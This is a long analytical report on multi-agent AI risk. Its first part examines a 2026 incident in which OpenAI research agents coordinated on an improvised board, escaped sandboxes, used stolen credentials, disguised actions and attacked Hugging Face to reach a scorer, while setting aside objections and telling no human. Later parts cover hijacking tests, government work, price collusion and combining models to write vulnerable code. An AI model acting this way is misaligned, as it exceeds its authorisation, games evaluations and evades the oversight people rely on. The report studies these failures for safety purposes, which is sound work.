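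METR's evidence about motive comes from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An AI classifier judged that about 60 of them mainly wanted to understand or reach the scorer, and that about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. It found at least some interest in the scorer in 97 agents and in solutions or records in 89. METR had no time to inspect these labels closely. The evidence that nearly all the agents cared about the scorer is therefore fairly good, but the ranking of the two motives is unreliable. OpenAI's explanation is similar to METR's, since both describe cheating. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own investigation, also gave a similar explanation, according to Fortune, saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

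### How work and information spread

The agents built a rough organisation that nobody had designed for them. About ten hours after the board opened, an agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder passed on its notes, and the new agent became the most important coordinator of the early work. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. In METR's random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator.

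The agents also developed rules that let an agent veto a plan or ask others to hold off from using a shared resource. Some set up personal mailboxes when the main board became too crowded. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, several began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages.

These rules worked unevenly. One agent announced a risky plan and allowed about 40 seconds for a veto. At least one other agent accepted a signed message without checking the signature. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent complains that another is blocking its work and ignoring requests to pause.

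More surprisingly, some agents gave up their own chance of success. The scorer ran only after an agent had finished, so no agent could watch its own scoring, but it could leave behind a program that reported to the board once scoring began, at the risk of spoiling its own result. For such experiments, coordinators recruited agents that had little budget left. They also persuaded an agent with a very large budget to end its run early.

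Unlike the agents in the ten-firm case, these agents shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and METR noticed no free-riding. They cooperated readily, but on a project that nobody had authorised. Many of them would have scored highly on a test that rewarded only cooperation.

### Agents that objected

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this in its reasoning, then justified continuing with "task impossible, peers doing it". Another had decided that it shouldn't harm a real company's systems, but when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it took this as authorisation. Google DeepMind's researchers had described agents that carry out instructions without questioning them, whereas this agent questioned the plan but dropped its objection when an agent with no authority to give permission told it to proceed.

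A few agents refused outright. METR describes one that judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it. OpenAI quotes others that left the board, and says some agents took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. Other refusals were partial. One agent wanted access to a private dataset and asked the others to consent to a polite email to the dataset's owner. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first complied. METR thinks the agent that vetoed it probably took part in the attack too.

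Refusals made little difference overall. Of the 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began, more than 90% joined the attack, though some perhaps only briefly. No agent is known to have told a person. In a scan of about 1,300 transcripts, METR found between three and six agents that considered doing so. According to the AI system that analysed these cases, some agents reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to reach anyone. Some took their concern to the message board and treated the other agents as the proper authority.

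### Would one agent have done the same?

Agents were willing to use other people's credentials even when they weren't part of a large group. On 13 May an agent in training used a stranger's exposed Hugging Face credential to search for a missing file. Individual agents also made the main discoveries in July.

Working as a group made it much easier for the agents to combine discoveries. Suppose a break-in requires two discoveries, and each of 1,000 agents independently has a 1 in 500 chance of making each one. If the agents are isolated, a single agent has to make both, and the chance that any of them does is about 0.4%. If they share what they find, different agents can make the two discoveries, so the chance rises to about 75%, and all 1,000 agents can then use the result.

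The real case was less clear-cut, because one agent both found the credentials and obtained the first confidential data. METR says the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. But its examples mostly concern the research into the scorer, and METR says it would take further experiments to know how hard those milestones were to reach.

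Giving the same model the same tasks with no way for agents to communicate would help show how much communication contributed to the attack. METR couldn't run this experiment because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident. Based on the evidence, I think a lone agent might well have gained some access to Hugging Face, but would have been unlikely to match the speed and breadth of the attack. The agents went from running code in one place to high-level control across several of Hugging Face's computing clusters in under 13 hours.

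### How firm the findings are

METR based its counts on good records. It looked for the actions that had produced a random sample of 100 messages, and it estimates that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

METR's account of what the agents were thinking is less reliable. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the units of text a model processes), so METR had to use AI reviewers to read them. The reviewers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR found that they made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, and it couldn't rule out that they had deliberately misled it. About 7% of the transcripts also contained actions that the agents under review had disguised. All the cases METR found were small and obvious experiments, but better disguises would have been harder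 to find.

OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. METR could cover only the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything it read dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, the extent of the damage, the quality of the safeguards, and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the company removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. METR admits that it kept in mind the need not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

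A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blames OpenAI for these terms and wants investigators to have the kind of access that the US transport accident board has, required by law if necessary. METR calls the exercise an excellent precedent. It was much better than relying on OpenAI's account alone, since METR's reading of the motive differs from the company's. But an investigator that can't examine the training or the safeguards can't say which change would have prevented the attack.

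We have only OpenAI's explanation for why the agents looked for improvised channels. OpenAI believes they learned to do so because it had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply, while the overall rate stayed about level. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, because OpenAI doesn't compare the run with a similar one without the collaboration training.

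### Which of the predicted failures occurred

Earlier agendas had described several parts of the incident quite well, and others hardly at all.

| Failure described beforehand | What happened in 2026 | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Many agents overload a shared resource (Google DeepMind) | Agent traffic took the software service offline on 4 July | Closely, though this came before the attack |
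| A false signal spreads through a group (Google DeepMind) | Agents told newcomers about a scoring check that didn't exist | Closely |
| Similar models fail together and spread the failure by messaging (OpenAI, 2023) | About 95% of the attackers ran on the same model | Closely |
| A warning never reaches anyone who can act on it (Anthropic) | Some agents raised concerns only with other agents | Partly, since most raised none |
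| Specialised agents do together what none can do alone (Google DeepMind) | Agents took on different roles | Partly, since nearly all had the same underlying abilities |
| Acceptable actions add up to serious harm (Anthropic) | Agents took actions that they recognised as unauthorised | Poorly |

The poor fit in the last row matters most for the agendas. In the failures that Anthropic's Alignment Science team described, like the one in the ten-firm case, each agent behaves acceptably. The agents in the July incident were individually misaligned as well as harmful together.

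METR found only a few explicit trades among the agents, which mostly helped one another without asking for anything in return, so this was also not the kind of market that would produce a patchwork AGI. The agents had escaped their sandboxes but still ran on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July.

Google DeepMind uses the term "structural risk" for harm from multi-agent dynamics that changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented. Multi-agent dynamics clearly contributed to the attack, but the rest of the definition doesn't fit. One company owned the agents, the test and the network. When OpenAI replayed the incident with its new monitoring, the system raised an alert before the breach. In early experiments, the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's products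 also reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. These are OpenAI's own results, obtained with hindsight. But they would have to be badly wrong for the incident to count as structural, because a test without any shared service would have left the agents without their message board.

No single agent was essential to the attack. A smaller message board had appeared five hours before the main one, so the attack might have happened even if the founder had behaved perfectly. But a developer doesn't align its agents one at a time. A change to the research model would have changed about 95% of the attackers, all but the roughly 35 that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

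The same behaviour could become a structural risk if the agents had many owners. Suppose the 700 attackers had belonged to 40 companies and had met on a public website. If one company had corrected its own model, the other 39 companies' agents would have continued. METR notes that improvised message boards have already appeared in incidents with other companies' agents.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. It also removed the shared software service from its research sandboxes and began adding several independent barriers between the sandboxes and the internet.

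In August OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen and attack its own research systems, and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. On 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to test the models' behaviour and the new safeguards. Some other research was slowly resuming. The conditions OpenAI described for going ahead were general evidence of alignment and working safeguards, and didn't include a separate test of how agents behave in groups.

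Several of the lasting changes concern communication between agents. OpenAI is building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions, and it plans more training and testing for agents that receive messages through unverified channels. It is also writing rules for when staff must escalate problems, including unauthorised coordination between agents. Such a rule might have changed the decision of 27 June, when staff had found the message board but let the test continue.

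Distrust of instructions would probably have stopped the agent that obeyed the word "GO", but it would have done less to stop the others. METR examined the motives of 100 agents, and the classifier found that only 25 had joined because of a direct assignment or a division of labour. Many of the rest seem to have joined because they read that the attack was working and hoped to learn something from it. Distrusting instructions on a message board doesn't prevent an agent from copying the methods it finds there.

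OpenAI now rewards models for recognising that a task is broken and for stopping safely or asking for help. This may be a more promising change, although it has nothing to do with groups. Nearly all the tasks on the board came from the unsolved set, so agents that stopped when stuck would have had little reason to look for one another. However, the remedy depends on the task being impossible. Agents with difficult but solvable tasks would still have something to gain from pooling their work. OpenAI also continues to train its models to collaborate when it gives them the official tool, so they will have to learn to help each other through that tool but not through unofficial channels.

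## Government institutes in the United Kingdom, the United States and Australia

OpenAI could remove the shared software service from its sandboxes because it owned everything in the test. When agents belong to several companies, no single company can make such a change for all of them. Governments could in principle, and the United Kingdom, the United States and Australia have each begun work on agents. The UK has mainly funded research, the US is developing voluntary standards, and Australia has commissioned an analysis of what can go wrong when agents from different organisations interact.

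### The UK's grants for systemic safety

The UK's AI Security Institute, known as the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, measures the risks of advanced AI to inform governments, and also funds outside research. Its *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* defines systemic safety as work on the wider risks to society from deploying AI, beyond the capabilities of individual models. The focus is wider because, according to the institute's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants*, danger depends on both the models and the systems and infrastructure in which they operate.

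Interaction between agents is only a small part of systemic safety as the institute defines it. For example, a hospital might buy a model that reads scans very accurately. If its radiologists then lose the habit of checking the results, a rare fault could harm many patients, even though the model is as good as it was in testing. More tests of the model would not reveal this problem.

The government announced the grants at the AI Seoul Summit on 22 May 2024 (UK government, *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*). The first phase opened later that year with £4 million for about 20 projects, at up to £200,000 each (UK government, *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*). The other £4.5 million was for later phases.

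The UK AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* lists the winning projects, whose teams had 12 months for their work. More than 300 teams applied. Over 150 outside reviewers cut the list to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and the institute made the final choice. Judging by the titles, six of the 20 projects are about agents, and three of those are about how agents interact. A team at the University of Edinburgh is studying agents in competitive and cooperative games, a team at Leeds is studying strategy and cooperation among agents in telecoms, and Yali Du at King's College London is evaluating cooperation in systems of generative agents. The other three are about agents that operate computers, agents in judicial decision-making, and agents that help check whether information is true.

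Even if all three interaction projects received the maximum, they would account for £600,000, or 15% of the first phase. That would still exceed the share of multi-agent work that Delaney and colleagues found in the companies' published research, which was about 5% on a generous count. Most of the remaining money went to subjects such as disinformation, workers' skills, medical AI and privacy.

The institute hopes the work on games will show how competition or collusion might emerge without any designer intending it. Games suit this purpose because the researcher knows every player's score and can calculate what the group has lost. The results are harder to apply to a real shared service, where nobody knows what each firm's request is worth. The Leeds project may help, since telecom networks have real capacity limits that many users share.

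The institute's own research agenda, from May 2025, concentrates more on what a model or a single agent can do. Its risk areas include cyber misuse, dual-use science and autonomous systems, and its work on remedies covers safeguards, control and alignment. The agenda also includes societal resilience, but it has no separate area for interaction between agents.

Later funding has been closer to the institute's agenda than to its systemic safety grants. In March 2026 the institute awarded £27 million to 60 teams in eight countries under its Alignment Project (Griffin, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*). This is almost seven times the funding for the first phase of the systemic safety grants, and the average award of £450,000 is more than twice the maximum for a systemic safety project. Some of the alignment projects draw on economics and could well deal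 with incentives between agents. But the programme as a whole aims to make AI systems safer and more predictable, which does not rule out group failures such as predictable agents together exhausting a database.

The institute also tests agents in realistic conditions. In August 2026 it reported on 122 test runs with access to the live internet. It found 19 unsanctioned actions, which occurred in 10 of the runs (about 8%).

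### American standards for agents

The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because an executive order of 29 September 2026 required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

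The centre's early work on agents was about hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical blog post by its staff from January 2025, describes tests of an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in simulated workplaces. The strongest attack already known to researchers succeeded 11% of the time. The staff then worked with a red team from the UK institute, whose strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. An agent that resists known attacks may therefore be far less secure than it seems. Making 25 attempts at each attack also raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

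These tests measure whether one agent stays loyal to its user. In January 2026 the centre asked a broader set of questions in NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). The request covers three kinds of security risk:

- An attacker manipulates the agent through hostile data, either in training or in use.
- Someone has deliberately planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off.
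- A model that nobody has tampered with still threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system, for example because it pursues the wrong goal.

The last of these covers the ten firms, since a database that their agents overload is no longer fully available. It doesn't cover pricing agents that learn to keep prices high, because every computer system involved works as it should, even though customers lose money.

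Three of the request's 24 main questions mention groups of agents. They cover which threats are unique to multi-agent systems, whether protections work differently in them, and how well people manage the risks when agents deal with various counterparties, including other agents. None of the three is among the nine questions NIST picked out for respondents with little time.

Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) summarise the replies for the centre in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*. Respondents widely agreed that agents bring new security threats, that these threats discourage adoption, and that the usual principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. They asked the government for practical guidance, help with sharing information, and standards. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), the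 most common position, shared by Amazon and Microsoft, was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks rather than build a new one for agents.

In February, before the deadline for replies, the centre launched a larger programme. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three lines of work: industry-led standards, open protocols for agents to work together, and research on agent security and identity. One aim is for agents to "interoperate smoothly across the digital ecosystem". If the programme succeeded, agents with different owners would interact more, creating more opportunities for harm between them.

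The research on identity could help with that harm. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes this research as a way to make multi-agent interactions secure. Reliable identifiers would tell the operator of the ten firms' database whose agent sent each bulk request, which it needs to know to charge a fee. The operator would still have to decide to charge one, and identifiers wouldn't help it set the amount.

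NIST has gone furthest towards separating groups of agents from single agents in a related project on control overlays. An overlay adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls for information systems to one kind of technology. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes five overlays, including one for single agents and another for multi-agent systems. As of October 2026, the project had released only one outline, which covered predictive AI, such as software that ranks job applicants.

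The multi-agent overlay is also narrow. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, it is for agents that work "in concert" and cooperate to achieve complex goals. The company that uses AI to buy supplies could apply it to its own searching, negotiating and checking agents, but not to its buying agent and a supplier's selling agent, which don't share a goal. American work on agents therefore addresses interaction, but mainly as a security question and mostly among agents that share a goal.

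The centre may struggle to finish even this. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a story from the Associated Press, reports that the centre has $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and that it has stopped publishing its research. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that the Trump administration also planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Critics fear political pressure could alter or mute the centre's findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money.

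### Australia's three tiers of governance

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, published on 10 August 2026, gives considerable attention to agents whose owners want different things, while the British grants and the American standards give them little. Five researchers at the Gradient Institute, a research organisation in Australia, wrote it for the country's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

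Work on the report began with conversations with companies, including marketplaces, insurers and financial firms. As of mid-2026, few of these had deliberately connected agents to one another. The companies mostly used agents to help their own staff, or gave customer-facing agents very narrow jobs. The main exception was programming, where one agent often divides a task among several others. Much of the report therefore covers problems that companies can expect but don't have yet.

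Some organisations may not realise that their agents interact with agents controlled by others. For example, a company may build a service agent for human customers, and a customer may then send an AI assistant to deal with it. The company no longer controls every agent in the system, even though it has changed nothing.

The Gradient Institute sorts deployments into three tiers, according to the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common:

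- Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent and can change any of them.
- Under federated governance, several organisations accept shared rules, either by mutual agreement or because a marketplace sets them.
- In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority, and an agent may not know who owns the other, or even whether it is an agent.

#### What changes at the boundary

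The report's main concerns within one organisation are that agents misunderstand one another and that errors spread. It illustrates both with an episode from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, while four of them were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude created an empty file with a matching name, and the agents that found it took it as proof that the list existed. They spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

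Using models from different companies didn't prevent this. A record of who created each file, and on what evidence, would have been a better remedy because it would have exposed the empty file. A single organisation can require such records from all its agents.

The buyer loses that power when its agents deal with a supplier's agents. The supplier's agents may give a word such as "deadline" a different meaning. Unlike the buyer's own checking agent, they also have reason to overstate the supplier's costs or hide a better offer.

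Mistakes also become harder to undo. In one of the report's examples, a company authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware, then cuts the limit to $10,000 during several days of negotiation. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Within one company, a manager could cancel the order, but here the seller may already have shipped the goods, and the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

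#### Who must apply each control

For each failure, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* identifies the conditions that make it likely, the controls that could prevent or limit it, and who is able to apply them. It recommends no particular set, because a low-stakes deployment may need fewer controls than a dangerous one. The main entries for federated systems look like this in simplified form:

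| Failure | What makes it likely | What each organisation can do | What the marketplace or joint agreement can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents interpret the same message differently | Companies use terms in different ways | Use structured messages, not free text | Define shared terms and enforce message formats |
| Malicious instructions spread between agents | Agents read text from sources their owners don't control | Filter inputs and limit permissions | Keep agents on monitored channels and trace where data came from |
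| An agent bargains in bad faith | One side knows more or is more capable | Have a person approve large or irreversible deals | Set rules of conduct, track reputations and settle disputes |
| Agents exhaust a shared resource | Each gains by using more | Very little by itself | Set quotas or prices, and slow or stop use near the limit |
| Pricing agents keep prices high | Agents adapt to one another's prices | Monitor its own agents' reasoning and messages | Make that monitoring compulsory and watch prices across the market |
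| Many agents react to one signal at once | Similar agents see the same information | Very little by itself | Delay transactions and pause activity |
| An agent agrees to an unauthorised deal | The agent's authority is out of date | Have a person review important commitments | Make both sides confirm the terms, and allow time to cancel |

The row on shared resources describes the ten firms. The Gradient Institute lists no controls that would be useful if only one firm applied them. It cites simulations by Piatti and colleagues in which groups of language models managed a shared resource, such as a fishery. Given neutral instructions, the models usually exhausted the resource quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available.

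People have often preserved shared resources through monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that increase with each offence. The institute bases its controls for agents on that experience. This seems a better starting point than newly invented rules, though people who share a fishery, unlike agents, have to live with their neighbours' opinion of them.

Some controls only work if everyone has already set up the necessary records. If a group of agents causes harm, for example, investigators need to combine logs from several companies and link each agent to an owner. Like Tomašev and colleagues, the report proposes shared identifiers and a tamper-resistant log. Each company would sign the record of its own agents' actions so that it can't later offer a different version, though the signature doesn't prove that the record is true. Even a perfect log won't identify a single agent at fault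 if the harm came from a combination of many reasonable actions.

#### One example, from risk to control

In the report's example of price collusion, several large businesses sell the same goods in an online marketplace. Each has an agent that sets its prices, with instructions to maximise that business's profit. The marketplace forbids collusion, and nobody has told the agents to collude.

Suppose two agents sell items that cost them 10 each. At a price of 16, they each sell 80 items a day and make 480. One agent tries 15, attracts all the customers for a day, sells 170 items and makes 850. The next day its rival also charges 15, so each sells 85 items and makes 425. The price cut earns the first agent an extra 370 on the first day but loses it 55 on every day after that, so by the seventh of those days it has made less than if it had stayed at 16. An agent that tries this a few times will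 learn to leave the price at 16. If its rival learns the same, both can keep prices high without ever communicating.

The Gradient Institute cites evidence that pricing software can have this effect. A study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues found that margins rose by roughly 36% after stations adopted algorithmic pricing in markets with two or three competitors. That software did not use language models, but researchers have since seen agents built on language models collude in simulations.

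The first control is for each seller to monitor its agent's reasoning, which might contain an explicit statement that undercutting doesn't pay. But the seller profits from the high price, so it has little reason to look. The marketplace must therefore require sellers to monitor their agents and report what they find. It must also ensure that nobody trains the agents to hide suspicious reasoning.

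If that fails, the marketplace can look for sellers whose prices rise together and suspend their agents. The report somewhat overstates how reliably this reveals collusion. Prices also rise together when a shared supplier charges more, and a marketplace that sees prices but not costs can't easily tell the difference. It may not want to find out either, if it earns a percentage of each sale. In this example, somebody outside the marketplace, such as a competition authority, therefore needs the power to require the sellers to disclose their costs.

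#### Open environments and the limits of the tiers

On the open internet, there may be no marketplace to impose rules. The report gives a company that wants to operate there two main choices. It can restrict its agent to a narrow task, with few tools and fixed procedures, so that a hostile counterparty can't make it do much harm. Or it can give the agent more freedom and have it look for other agents that voluntarily follow the same standards, but it must then be able to verify that they do.

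The narrow option is safer at present. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers found 506 attempts within 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents. Another investigation found that anyone could edit a post without logging in. Someone could therefore change the instructions in a post after an agent's owner had approved it but before the agent read it.

OpenAI's incident of July 2026 doesn't fit neatly into the report's three tiers. One company owned every agent, so the incident belongs under singular governance. But the agents found an unofficial channel on their own, inside that company's systems. The report calls it "substrate escape" when an agent starts to use channels its owner doesn't govern, and introduces this risk only at the federated tier, where an outsider tries to draw the agent away. A company that used the tiers as a checklist and stopped at singular governance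 might not look for unofficial channels.

The evidence behind the rest of the report is also uneven. Misunderstandings between agents are common in existing systems, but much of the evidence for bad-faith bargaining and overuse of resources comes from simulations. Many of the controls for federated systems are proposals that few marketplaces have tried on agents.

### Level of analysis, money and legal force

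The three governments have put their effort into quite different parts of the problem.

| | Main level of analysis | Money | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK systemic safety grants | The settings where AI operates, with three projects on interaction | £4 million in the first phase, of which at most £600,000 is for interaction | None, since the grants only pay for research |
| US standards work | One deployed agent, with some work on groups that cooperate | $10 million a year for the whole centre | Voluntary |
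| Australian framework | One organisation's group of agents, and agents of several owners | One report that the department paid for | None, and it commits the government to nothing |

Even the UK and US institutes have very different budgets. The Associated Press puts the US centre's budget at about one-eighth of the UK institute's, which would give the UK institute roughly $80 million a year. The UK could therefore do much more on interaction than three small projects without new funding.

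American standards are the most likely to change what companies do. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advises financial institutions to take part early because the standards may come to influence procurement requirements and supervisors' actions. Although NIST's guidance is voluntary, a bank's supervisor might ask why the bank's agents don't follow it, or a government department might buy only from suppliers that do. But buyers and supervisors can enforce only what a standard contains, and a standard for securing one agent won't set a quota on a shared database.

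The Australian report, by contrast, identifies who could apply each control and which gaps are nobody's responsibility. Its weakness is that it deliberately makes no policy recommendations, so others must decide whether to legislate.

### Testing several companies' agents together

Testing is one such gap. A company can't properly evaluate a market that includes other companies' agents, because it doesn't know how their owners have configured them. It can use imitations or more copies of its own agent, but then it is testing its own assumptions about the others. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls for shared arenas where agents from several organisations interact over long periods and all participants see the results. A public institute would be a natural host for these arenas.

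An institute could begin with very little special access. For the price of a few subscriptions, and subject to the companies' terms of use, it could put commercially available agents into a simulated version of the ten-firm case and measure their combined loss, first without a fee for bulk requests and then with one. This would show how the products behave together in that setting, even if the institute knew nothing about how they worked.

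However, the number of possible tests grows very quickly. If five companies each supply one agent and the institute tries each agent with three sets of instructions, there are 15 versions and 120 possible pairs, including pairs of the same version. The agents won't always make the same choices, so the institute might run each pair 50 times, which takes 6,000 runs. For a market of ten agents drawn from these versions, there are nearly two million possible line-ups before any repeat runs. The institute would have to choose the few that most resembled real markets.

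To choose well, the institute would need the companies' help. Their records would show which instructions and tools customers give agents, and which other agents those agents usually interact with. The institute would also need to see the agents' reasoning to judge whether two sellers raised prices for the same innocent reason or had each learned not to compete. The companies would also have to keep the tested versions available, which OpenAI had not done for METR.

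Tests of unreleased models, or of models without their usual safeguards, would also need a properly closed environment, which Anthropic's outside evaluator had failed to provide. An arena with agents from five companies could fail in more ways, and it would be less clear who should shut it down.

A government institute has some advantages as a host for joint testing, which Delaney and colleagues had noted could expose trade secrets and raise antitrust concerns. Each company could show its agent's reasoning to the institute without showing it to competitors, and the institute could publish results for the whole group. But the institute would need the right to publish them even if a company objected. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, and if five companies each had that right over a joint test, there might be little left to publish. If the institute had stopped publishing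 its research, as the American one has, companies would have little reason to correct problems that the public never hears about.

Companies would also have to take part in joint testing. The Australian report suggests using shared agreements to make it compulsory, so a marketplace could refuse entry to any agent that hadn't been jointly tested. This would work where there is a marketplace, but on the open internet only a law could require the testing, and the company with the most disruptive agent would have the least reason to volunteer.

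## The Cooperative AI Foundation's agenda and other independent work

Well before the Australian report, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) suggested in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that governments could help competing developers test their agents together. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a non-profit whose board included Dario Amodei and Allan Dafoe in 2024, published it in February 2025 as its first technical report. Seven of the 44 authors listed Google DeepMind among their affiliations and one listed Anthropic, but this doesn't mean either company endorses the report.

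Hammond and colleagues cover only dangers that arise, become much worse, or change in kind when several AI systems interact. They leave out the alignment of a single system, which they consider important but many other researchers already study.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by whether the agents want the same outcome and whether people want them to cooperate.

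Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but take incompatible actions. To demonstrate it, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, training them further on a narrow set of examples. One copy learned the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Another model described each traffic scene, and the two drivers then chose what to do. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 for models without the extra training. This result was nearly guaranteed, because the researchers trained the models on conflicting rules. But each driver followed its own rule correctly, so testing either one alone would have revealed no fault.

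Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for any case in which agents with different but overlapping goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any other. The ten firms that overload their shared service are an example. As evidence, Hammond and colleagues cite the same simulations by Piatti and colleagues that the Gradient Institute later cited. These tested 15 language models on a fishery, a common pasture and a pollution problem. Even with the best models, the shared resource survived in only 54% of cases. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figure is weak evidence of how today's agents would do.

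Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, usually secret and at somebody else's expense. Hammond and colleagues' main market example is the German petrol stations. They cite the 2020 version of the study, which estimated that margins rose 28% where two stations competed. Collusion can also occur between agents that have no reason to compete, such as a model and its monitor that share a harmful goal.

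Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as agents get better at communicating and predicting one another. But conflict and collusion come from the agents' goals, so more capable agents could make them worse.

### Seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues also identify seven risk factors, which can overlap and can each contribute to more than one kind of failure.

| Risk factor | How it can lead to harm | Example |
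|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | An agent gains by hiding or faking what it knows | An agent that researchers trained to maximise trading profits learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, which misled other traders |
| Network effects | Connections between agents spread a small fault widely | In a simulated network of up to a million agents, one doctored image could pass harmful instructions to all of them |
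| Selection pressures | Developers and users keep the agents that win, whatever made them win | An agent that developers score against its rivals may learn spite, since a rival's loss counts as its gain |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that react to one another start a runaway loop | In 2011 two pricing bots on Amazon ended up asking $24 million for a biology textbook |
| Commitment and trust | Agents miss good deals because they can't rely on promises, but a way to make promises binding also makes threats binding | The Soviet "Dead Hand" system could guarantee a nuclear launch even if the country's leaders were incapacitated |
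| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that none of its members has | Moderation bots that each try to increase engagement could together shift users' political views |
| Multi-agent security | Attackers use or target several agents at once | An attacker combines a capable but cautious model with a weaker one that will do anything |

Two simple pricing rules can create a runaway loop even if neither looks dangerous to the seller who wrote it. Suppose one bot always charges 1% less than its rival, while the rival always charges 25% more than the first bot. Each round raises the price by about 24%, so a $50 book reaches $24 million after about 60 rounds.

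Network effects can also occur without an attacker. Hammond and colleagues took 100 news articles and had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each. GPT-3.5 then rewrote every article repeatedly in different styles, for example for teenagers or as humour. After each rewrite, the researchers tested how many of the original questions GPT-3.5 could still answer from the text. The share fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, an average loss of roughly 6% of the remaining correct answers each time. An editor who compared only consecutive versions might accept a loss of that size. However, the test counts a missing fact as a failure, and an article for teenagers may leave out details on purpose, so the drop doesn't mean that 40% of the facts had become false.

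Vallinder and Hughes studied selection by having models play a repeated game in which cooperation benefits the group but disadvantages the individual. Later generations of agents could inherit the strategies that had done best. Groups of Anthropic's Claude kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time. GPT-4 started at around 70% and declined, and Google's Gemini was often below 60%. These models are now old, but the experiment still suggests that a model's initial dispositions influence which way selection pushes it, and that a developer could therefore address the problem before release.

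In the strongest experiment in the report, Jones and colleagues tried to get AI models to write code with a deliberate vulnerability. Claude 3 Opus could write such code but usually refused, while a version of Meta's Llama 2 70B with its safeguards disabled would try but wasn't capable enough. Each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time. When Claude did difficult parts that looked harmless and Llama did the rest, the researchers succeeded 43% of the time. Claude's safeguards didn't fail, since its share of the work included nothing it should have refused. Anthropic could have tested Claude thoroughly and still missed the danger, which depended on another company's model.

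Emergent agency has the least evidence. Hammond and colleagues call their discussion speculative and say they know of no example among advanced AI agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 come closer to being one, but most of them individually had the goal of learning about the scorer, so their behavior can be explained without a separate group goal.

### What Hammond and colleagues ask for

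Hammond and colleagues want researchers to test groups of agents for how well they cooperate and for dangerous abilities that no agent has alone. They also want studies of whether simulations predict what happens in real deployments, and they recommend adapting methods that let agents reward one another for cooperating. These methods had worked mainly in simple games with much simpler agents, and in early 2025 nobody had really transferred them to agents built on language models.

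They suggest that governments could fund this research and pay for shared infrastructure. Companies will probably build the parts that make agents more useful, such as protocols for exchanging messages, but have less reason to build tools for reporting incidents, because the benefits go mostly to other people. Regulators could also require records of which products depend on which models, to show which products might fail together.

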